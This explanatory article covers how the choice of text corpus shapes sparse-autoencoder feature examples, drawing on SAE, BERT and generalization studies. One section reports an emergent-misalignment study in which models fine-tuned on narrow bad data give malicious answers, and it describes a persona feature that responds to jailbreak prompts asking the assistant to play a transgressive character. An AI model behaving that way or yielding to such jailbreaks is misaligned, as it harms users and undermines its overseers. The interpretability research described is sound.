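# Choosing the text corpus for sparse-autoencoder feature activation examples

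## What is a feature activation example, and where does the corpus come in?

A feature activation example is a passage of text marked to show how strongly one feature of a sparse autoencoder activates on each word or piece of a word. Researchers use these examples to work out what a language model represents internally. They collect passages on which a feature activates, look for what the passages have in common, and write a short description such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The passages come from a larger body of text, the corpus, and the choice of corpus affects what the researchers see.

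A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token, and the later layers use these vectors to predict the next token. A single entry of the vector, often called a neuron, rarely has one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to separate those combinations.

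Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled somewhat since their first successes. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review large evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a concept named in advance and at steering a model towards one. They argue that SAEs are still powerful for discovering concepts nobody specified beforehand. Researchers who use SAEs this way learn the concept from the examples, so a bad choice of text can lead directly to a wrong finding.

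### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f(x)$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

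$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. For feature $i$, the encoder multiplies $x$ by one row of weights, adds one offset, and keeps the result if it is positive. The feature "fires" on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$. Some papers call a feature a "latent" to distinguish the autoencoder's dictionary entry from any concept the language model may use.

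Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding $x$ accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an average of fewer than 300 features fired per token. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. The SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, while the Gemma Scope SAEs set to zero any activation below a threshold learned for each feature. The design therefore affects whether a weak response counts as firing.

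After training, the weights are fixed, so a given token in a given passage always gets the same activation. Switching corpora changes only which of a feature's activations people see, not the feature itself.

### From raw text to a dashboard

Researchers usually read activation examples on a dashboard, a page about one feature. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts many of these dashboards. Its documentation, *SAE Features*, lists what they contain: basic statistics, the top activations, the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and often an explanation written by a language model.

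Making a dashboard starts with choosing the display corpus, the text from which the examples will come. The PyPI page for *SAEDashboard*, a widely used tool, shows that the user supplies the dataset and the number of passages. For one Gemma 2 feature, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. They come from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text, that excludes copyrighted material.

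Researchers then cut the text into sequences. The context length is the number of tokens the model reads in one sequence. Because the model computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, a short sequence can leave out earlier text that would have changed the activation. Gao and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues measured how often features fire on sequences of 1,024.

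Many models also expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every input. This token represents no text, and its activations can differ so much from those on other tokens that researchers often discard them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) began each 256-token sequence with a BOS token but discarded its activations when interpreting Gemma features, because they had learned that the SAEs were trained without them.

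The researcher then runs the language model on every sequence, takes the activation vector at the chosen layer for each token, and passes it through the encoder. This gives a table with one row per token and one column per feature, and almost every entry is zero. Each feature's examples and firing count come from its column.

Most dashboards give the most prominent place to the passages with the highest activations, which can make a feature look more specific than it is. When Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5 were Arabic, but only 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active were. Templeton and colleagues therefore also drew random examples from "buckets", equal slices of the range between zero and the highest activation. However, Paulo and colleagues found that examples from every tenth of the range sometimes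 led to explanations too broad to be useful, whereas explanations written from top examples alone were concise and specific but didn't cover the feature's full range.

Finally, a person or a language model writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues gave the explaining model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. Bricken and colleagues gave theirs up to 49 examples: ten from the top of the activation range, 24 from lower intervals, five at random, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appeared in other contexts. The last group helps distinguish a feature for the word "the" from a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning.

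### One invented feature, start to finish

Suppose feature 412 of an SAE responds to kitchen measures. The display corpus has four sentences, each a separate sequence. A BOS token precedes each sentence in the model's input, but the researcher leaves it out of the results.

Take the token "cups" in the first sentence. Multiplying its activation vector by the encoder's weights for feature 412 gives 7.0, and the offset is −0.6, so the activation is 6.4. For "flour" the product is only 0.2. The sum is −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero. Doing the same for every token gives these values:

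| Sentence | Tokens, with full stop | Where feature 412 fires | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two cups of flour. | 6 | "two" 1.2, "cups" 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Stir in one teaspoon of salt. | 7 | "one" 0.9, "teaspoon" 7.1 | 7.1 |
| The team won two cups. | 6 | "cups" 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The train left at noon. | 6 | nowhere | 0 |

The feature fires on 5 of 25 tokens, or 20%. The two recipe sentences rank highest, and anyone who read only those would label the feature "kitchen measures". If the researcher splits the activation range, 0 to 7.1, into two equal buckets, the sentence about the team falls into the lower one. A sample from that bucket would show that the feature also responds weakly to another kind of cup.

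If we replace the recipe sentences with "The match ended in a draw." and "Rain fell on the pitch.", the feature stays at zero on both. The corpus still has 25 tokens, but the feature fires on only one of them (4%). The sentence about the team's two cups becomes the top example, and the natural label is "sports trophies". Without that sentence, the feature would never fire, even though its weights haven't changed.

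### Density on a corpus

Bricken and colleagues define a feature's density as the fraction of tokens on which it has a nonzero value. With the corpus $D$ written into the formula, the density of feature $i$ is

$$p_i(D) = P(f_i(x) > 0)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector of a token drawn at random from $D$. In practice the researcher divides the number of firings by the number of tokens. $D$ has to include the way the text was cut as well as the text, since the vectors depend on what comes earlier in the sequence. For feature 412 the change of corpus took $p_i(D)$ from 0.20 to 0.04.

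The dashboard's other activation-based contents depend on $D$ in the same way. The top examples are those with the highest activations in $D$. The bucket boundaries also change with the corpus, because the highest activation sets their upper edge. In the second corpus, the sentence about the team falls in the top bucket. Whoever writes the explanation can use only what $D$ contains.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 13 Arabic ones. On a corpus with no Arabic, at most the other 19% of firings would remain, most of them weak, and a reader would have little chance of guessing what the feature is for.

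Researchers can bypass the display corpus by typing in their own text. Neuronpedia lets visitors do this for every feature it hosts because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the highest-activating examples can mislead. But visitors must already have a guess worth testing, and that guess usually comes from the examples.

### The model's text, the autoencoder's text and the display text

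The display corpus is easy to confuse with the corpora used to train the language model and the SAE. The language model's training corpus determines which concepts the model learns. The SAE training corpus is the text on which the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations, and it determines which of those concepts get their own features. The display corpus is used after training to find out what those features respond to.

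Bricken and colleagues used the Pile for all three. They trained their small model on it, trained the SAE on the model's activations over it, and built the dashboards from a 100-million-token subset. The three differ for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic trained the model on an internal dataset and then fine-tuned it on conversations between a human and an assistant. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text resembling parts of the internal dataset, without any of the conversations. They drew the displayed examples from public data: the Pile, minus a component called Books3, and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They warn that these examples may not clearly show features that focus on the conversation format. The dashboard for such a feature could be full of loosely related web text even if the feature strongly affects how the model behaves as an assistant.

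### Dead, dense and interpretable

People who work with SAEs sort features with a few everyday labels, and each label rests on measurements over some corpus.

A dead feature is one that never fires across a given number of tokens. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million, and found that about 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. With the same cut-off, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Many of these features are failures of training, but others may fire only on text that the sample lacked. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features per layer over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web-based training corpus, and on average 15% of the features never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training text, the figure was only 1%.

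A dense feature fires on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10% in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took densities for the Gemma Scope SAEs from Neuronpedia. They also trained their own SAEs on OpenWebText and measured those densities on 100 million tokens of C4, another web corpus. Researchers had suspected that dense features were by-products of training. Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations, trained a new SAE on what was left, and got almost no dense features, which suggests that the originals reflected something in the model. Some dense features track a token's position in the sentence or its part of speech. Every text has these, so such features should be dense in almost any corpus. Feature 412, by contrast, passed the 10% threshold only because half of its corpus was recipes.

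A feature is interpretable if a person can describe in a few words when it fires, and the description also holds for passages that the person has not yet seen. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, measured this by having a language model predict activations from the description alone and correlating the predictions with the true values. Paulo and colleagues use tests that require less compute. In "detection", a model uses the description to pick out the passages on which the feature fires, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which it fires.

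Such scores can make a description look more accurate than it is. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. A test catches this kind of error only if it includes enough passages where the description applies but the feature doesn't fire. The test passages normally come from the same display corpus as the examples, so if the cases that would expose the error are missing when someone writes the description, they will usually be missing when someone checks it. For example, "sports trophies" would get a perfect score on the corpus without recipes.

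## Can the same unit seem to mean different things in different corpora?

Feature 412 is imaginary, but the same problem can occur with real neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons mean in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. With one test corpus, many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. With a second corpus, different meanings replaced many of the original ones. The researchers called this an "interpretability illusion".

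### One neuron, several corpora

BERT puts a special token at the start of every input and reads the sentence in both directions, so this token's vector can carry information about all the words that follow. A BOS token in a model that reads only from left to right can't do this. Many people use the vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this 768-entry vector from the final layer of BERT-base, without further training the model. They ran 624,712 sentences through it: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 samples from English Wikipedia as a whole, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

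They then ranked the sentences of each corpus by how strongly they activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences followed a different pattern in each corpus. The top Quora questions asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean, which on its own would suggest that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps that way of phrasing a question. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a record contract in 2010. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

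To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of them shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top ten for a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all 768 neurons, and the rest held ten sentences picked at random. The score of a sentence with vector $e_s$ along a direction $v$ is

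$$\langle e_s, v \rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{768} e_{s,j}\, v_j$$

For a single neuron, $v$ is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or a random sample.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
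|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The top sentences for random directions formed patterns as often as those for neurons, even though there was no reason to think BERT used the random directions for anything. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a direction to represent what the examples have in common.

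Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, but this figure is rough. The counts for the individual corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, so the "25 neurons" seem to be 25 pairings of a neuron with a corpus, and the average probably covers fewer different neurons. One set of ten sentences could also contain more than one pattern. Four samples from the same corpus might have produced several patterns too, but the researchers didn't make that comparison.

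### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to differences between the corpora, the way BERT groups similar sentences, and the people reading the lists.

The corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its vector. So the Quora question and the sentence from a novel that lie furthest in a given direction are in different places and may have nothing in common, even if they activate the neuron equally. When the researchers compared corpora two at a time, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other, so the top ten from a mixture of the two would have shown only one of the patterns.

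Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of patterns to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far edge of a corpus are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a subject whatever the direction represents. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. If a pattern comes from a local cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The researchers drew each set as a histogram and computed a "locality score", which is the area the two histograms share divided by the total area they cover together. The score is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms that don't overlap. The average was 0.026 where annotators had found a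 pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. Because both averages are so close to zero, the test seems to support only the weaker claim that clustering contributes to the patterns.

A few odd sentences also turn up repeatedly. One Quora question about a lyric featuring Snoop Dogg reached the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions that lay furthest from the rest took 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

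Some patterns may exist only in the reader's mind. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

### Concepts that hold everywhere and concepts that don't

BERT's directions may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways the model might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is *global*, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common from any starting point. If it is *dataset-level*, such a direction exists but works only within the region that one corpus occupies. If it is *local*, sentences about mathematics sit close together, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

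Top examples are a poor way to tell these apart. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that has nothing to do with the neuron. A neuron may also combine several global concepts. If it combines ten, the top ten sentences might each show a different one, and a reader would see no pattern even though the neuron responds to all ten.

The researchers therefore looked for global directions by counting tokens. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a given token appeared in each group. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. They tested the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each of the four corpora.

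| Corpora in which the pairing had to be monotonic | Share of neuron-token pairings |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five groups can fall in 120 orders, two of which are monotonic, so chance alone would give a monotonic result 1.7% of the time in a single corpus. The 1.9% for all four corpora should be compared with the chance of a monotonic result in four independent corpora, which is $(1/60)^4$, or about one in 13 million, rather than with the 1.7%. BERT does have some directions whose link to a word holds in every corpus tested, but more than nine out of ten pairings that were monotonic in one corpus were not monotonic in at least one of the others.

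The tokens that most often passed in all four corpora were the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". Most of the others near the top of the list were also common function words, though "god" was there too. The links that hold across corpora may therefore have more to do with grammar and style than with subject matter. The test favors this result, however, because it included only tokens that were common in novels, encyclopedia articles and Quora questions.

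### Reasons to expect less of this from SAE features

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis on the vectors of individual tokens, which SAEs for language models usually take as input. There are reasons to hope that SAE features would do better than BERT's neurons, but each reason has a weakness.

One difference is that an SAE feature is at zero on most tokens, while a BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence. Every corpus therefore produces a top ten for the neuron, even one where the neuron's concept never occurs. If an SAE feature's concept is missing from a corpus, the list of examples should be short or empty, which is less misleading than a false pattern. But weak, unrelated examples can move to the top instead, as the sentence about the team's two cups did for feature 412.

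An SAE's directions are also selected by training, so they aren't random like the ones that fooled the annotators, and an SAE is supposed to separate concepts that a BERT neuron may mix. Some evidence that this matters comes from the image model DINOv2. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares its SAE features with random vectors, scoring how well each captures a broad category. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. That is a large advantage, but only about one SAE feature in a thousand scored that high.

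A unit's apparent meaning also depends on what the reader sees. BERT's summary vector blends a whole sentence, so annotators had to guess which part of it had activated the neuron. The marked tokens in an SAE activation example rule out many wrong guesses, though not all. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose automatic label, about third-person singular verbs, was too broad. The feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the label failed to activate it.

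### Reasons to expect the illusion to persist

An SAE learns from activations, which carry the regularities of the text that produced them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this can lead researchers to mistake properties of the data for properties of the model. Suppose a model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If every data point falls on a complicated curve, the curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the model represents. A direction found this way might yield coherent examples on text that resembles the SAE's training corpus but not on other text. Such a direction would be what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a dataset-level concept. The post adds that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its training corpus.

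Whether a feature fires on a token also depends on the surrounding words. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many previously active features, even when the adjective fits the noun's meaning. The same word appears in very different contexts in novels, source code and encyclopedia articles, so a feature could easily fire on it in one corpus and not in another.

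*From Input to Output* (2026) shows that corpus examples can miss much of what activates a feature. Its method inserts vocabulary tokens into short templates and records which ones activate the feature, so it tests rare tokens as well as common ones. One feature responded to expressions for "in the" in several languages, including Italian "nella" and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, but its examples on Neuronpedia didn't include this multilingual pattern. Another feature repeatedly fired on "endforeach", a programming keyword that was missing from its examples. These are selected cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often a dashboard hides part of a feature's meaning.

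### Tests on SAE features

A feature can fit a hypothesis on one dataset but not on another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that show whether the model treats a question as answerable. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features, made for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. They chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, where the best single features were about 80% accurate. Several of those features also worked on equations, where the unanswerable cases contained an undefined variable, but did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

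At an earlier layer, the researchers found features that did work on BoolQ, but they weren't the ones selected using SQuAD. Someone who had only looked at SQuAD would have labelled the selected features "answerability", when they captured something narrower. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, makes the general point that a hypothesis can look true over a whole dataset but hold for only part of it.

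This is a harsher test than reading an ordinary dashboard, because picking the best of 131,000 features on one dataset favours features that happen to suit that dataset. Linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations also had trouble on new data, so the problem isn't unique to SAEs.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the meaning of the text fixed and changed its form. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and Serbian, along with paraphrases, and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token. The overlap between two texts was the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. Averaged across the model's layers, the overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Many features evidently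 respond to something that stays the same when the language, alphabet and wording change, whereas most of the BERT patterns did not carry over between Quora and Wikipedia.

The labels were less reliable. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders". At layer 53, the deepest with labels, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions. Selecting features that already fired on the English originals may have somewhat exaggerated this gap. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets is cleaner, because Karne used neither to select features. The features failed to fire on 34.6% of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the same sentences in Latin letters.

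A feature that stops activating when the text is in Serbian has a narrower range than its label implies. This failure differs from that of neuron 221, which seemed to take on a new meaning in each corpus. Karne's design can detect the first failure but not the second, because it doesn't check which Serbian passages would activate the feature most strongly.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the BERT experiment. They explained and scored the same SAE features separately on four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code from GitHub. They used two SAEs trained on the Pile, one for the small model Pythia-160M and one for the multilingual Apertus-8B. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the ten sequences with the highest activations. A language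 model then scored the explanation in four ways, including detection, fuzzing and "simulation", in which the model predicts the activations from the explanation.

Of the 258 Pythia features that fired on at least one corpus, 190 fired on all four. For Apertus, the figure was 189 of 264. Because the features are sparse, more than a quarter of them gave no examples in at least one corpus, where a BERT neuron would still have produced ten top examples. The small samples may explain some of these gaps, since each corpus supplied only 320,000 tokens.

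For the features that fired everywhere, van der Ben and colleagues asked whether those with high scores on one corpus also had high scores on the others. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient,

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{between}$ is the variation between features and $\sigma^2_{within}$ is the variation in one feature's score from corpus to corpus. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores. A value near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus says almost nothing about its score on another. Across the two models and four kinds of score, the coefficients ran from 0.02 to 0.41, and the researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Even between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict.

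Scores were just as unstable within a single corpus, so these numbers aren't necessarily evidence of the BERT illusion. When van der Ben and colleagues drew five different sets of ten examples from each feature's top 100 in the Pile, the coefficients ran from −0.08 to 0.35. For one feature, the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though all five explanations were nearly identical, so an unstable score needn't mean that the feature's apparent meaning has changed.

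The explanations themselves are better evidence. Van der Ben and colleagues turned each one into a vector with a text-embedding model and measured the cosine similarity between explanations of the same feature, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between corpora was 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 between draws from the Pile, and 0.85 and 0.84 between two explaining models. Changing the corpus therefore altered the explanations more than changing the sample did, and about as much as changing the model that wrote them. These scores don't suggest that the meanings changed completely, but embedding models often give high similarities even to unrelated short texts, so "song titles" and "dated events" might not score very low either.

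Van der Ben and colleagues compared fewer than 200 features per model and didn't count how many received explanations with different meanings. No published study appears to have compared the meanings of the same SAE features across corpora at scale, by collecting top examples separately from each corpus and having readers judge whether the patterns match. So there is no SAE figure to compare with the 2.5 patterns per neuron in BERT.

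## What do web text, chat transcripts, code and multilingual text each bring out?

The Quora questions and the novels in the BERT study were each a single kind of text, but many display corpora are mixtures. The Pile, for example, contains web pages, encyclopedia articles and source code, and a dashboard built on it ranks examples from all of them in one list. The list has a fixed length, so examples from a small part of the corpus can fill it.

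### How a mixture fills the top places

A hypothetical display corpus has 10 million tokens, of which 5% are code and the rest are prose. A feature fires on 1 in 1,000 tokens in both, which makes 500 firings in code and 9,500 in prose, but every activation in code is higher than every activation in prose. A dashboard with the top 20 examples will then show only code, and its readers would not guess that 95% of the firings are in prose. A random sample of 20 firings would contain only one from code on average.

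Code could fill the list of 20 examples even if it made up just 0.2% of the corpus. The feature would fire about 20 times in those 20,000 tokens, which is enough if each firing falls in a different passage.

More generally, let source $s$ make up a share $w_s$ of the $N$ tokens in the corpus, and let $T_s(a)$ be the share of that source's tokens on which the activation exceeds $a$. The expected number of tokens from source $s$ above $a$ is

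$$n_s(a) = N\,w_s\,T_s(a)$$

If every firing is in a separate passage, the cut-off for a list of $K$ passages is the activation $a$ at which the sources' counts of firings above $a$ add up to $K$. A source's share of the list depends on its size and on how often it produces the highest activations. Firings below the cut-off do not affect that share, however many there are.

### Web pages and chats

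Web text covers a wide range of subjects and styles but contains few conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Chat transcripts contain many instructions, refusals and stock assistant phrases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the same SAE features on both kinds of text in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, over text like its pre-training data. They then ranked features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after the bad fine-tuning. They added the direction of each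 of the top 1,000 features to the model's activations in turn, and found the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

To interpret the ten, they read top-activating examples from WebText, a collection of web pages, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The four strongest features looked like this:

| Feature and label | Top examples in WebText | Top examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
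|---|---|---|
| 10, "toxic persona" | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreak prompts and the resulting answers, or passages the user calls offensive |
| 89, "sarcastic advice" | Long passages of sarcastically bad advice | Sarcastic prompts, or answers that follow an instruction to be sarcastic |
| 31, "sarcasm/satire" | Descriptions of sarcastic or satirical remarks | Instructions to be sarcastic, and the answers |
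| 55, "sarcasm in fiction" | Sarcastic comments by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts, or answers in a sarcastic role |

The web and chat examples for the three sarcasm features share a theme but would lead to different labels. On web pages, the features look distinct because one responds to advice, one to reported speech and one to fiction. On chats, all three respond most strongly to requests for a sarcastic assistant, so a reader who saw only the chats might think they were duplicates. Their directions in activation space are more similar than those of random features, but not identical.

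The chat examples for feature 10 suggested a link to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. This link wasn't apparent from the web pages. In one WebText example, two wartime pilots joke about firing at mansions. Wang and colleagues tested the link on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature responded most to jailbreaks that tell the assistant to play a transgressive character. Such a prompt activated it more strongly than an ordinary instruction in 96% of random pairings, and more strongly than a jailbreak of another kind in 93%.

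The model changed along with the text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. For feature 10, Wang and colleagues describe the WebText reading as one of the base model and the chat reading as one of the model after chat training, so some of the difference could come from that training. The marked tokens were also of limited help, since the highest activations often fell on words with no obvious connection to toxicity or sarcasm.

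*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four models with public weights. It searched a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus for text linked to the features that control misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the interpretation of feature 10 based on WebText examples. However, a search limited to web documents is unlikely to return the jailbreak conversations in which such features may matter most.

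An SAE trained without chat text may still learn features that can only be understood from chat examples. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To find refusal features, they wrote a short exchange in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant declines, then looked for features that fired often and strongly on the assistant's tokens. Amplifying some of these features made the models refuse requests.

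A single exchange is a very narrow display corpus, though. A feature for apologies, or for sentences that begin with "I", would also fire on that refusal. The steering test can't fully rule out such features, because He and colleagues count any answer containing a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", as a refusal, so a feature that only made the model apologise could pass.

### Chat template tokens

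Unlike plain web text, chat transcripts also contain template tokens, special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking.

Features that fire mainly on template tokens are common, according to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and chats. Of the features the crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone, 40% fired mainly on template tokens.

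Template tokens affect how the chat model behaves. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, but used the chat model's own activations at the template tokens. Across 512 conversations, this brought predictions at least as close to the chat model's normal ones as adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features to the base activations did. Researchers who remove template tokens as formatting may therefore discard the best examples of what chat training changed.

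Examples of this kind are hard to read because the marked token may be the same in every passage, so the meaning has to come from the message before it. A researcher can make the meaning clearer by changing that message slightly. One feature reached an activation of 57.1 when the user asked "When were you scared?" and only 15.7 for "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond mostly to questions about the model itself. Another reached 47.9 on a hostile remark about French people and zero on a question about how to build a bomb. This feature is narrower than "harmful request", a label someone could easily have given it from a list of refused requests. Minder and colleagues also found features for false statements by the user, requests for a summary and the length of answer the user wants.

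### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Researchers have often looked for features that track reasoning by comparing activations on traces with activations on other text and keeping the features that differ most. But traces also have distinctive wording, such as "Wait", "But" or "Let" at the start of a sentence, and this method would also select a feature for one of these words.

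Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. They took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, general questions with written-out reasoning, and the Pile as ordinary text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every text and computed Cohen's $d$,

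$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R} - \bar{a}_i^{NR}}{s_{pooled}}$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{R}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{NR}$ are feature $i$'s averages on reasoning and non-reasoning text and $s_{pooled}$ is the pooled standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. The average $d$ of these features ran from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, which is a medium to large difference.

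Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the ordinary text. In some versions they put three tokens at the start or scattered them through the passage. In others they inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these shifts were small. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features had large increases, with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

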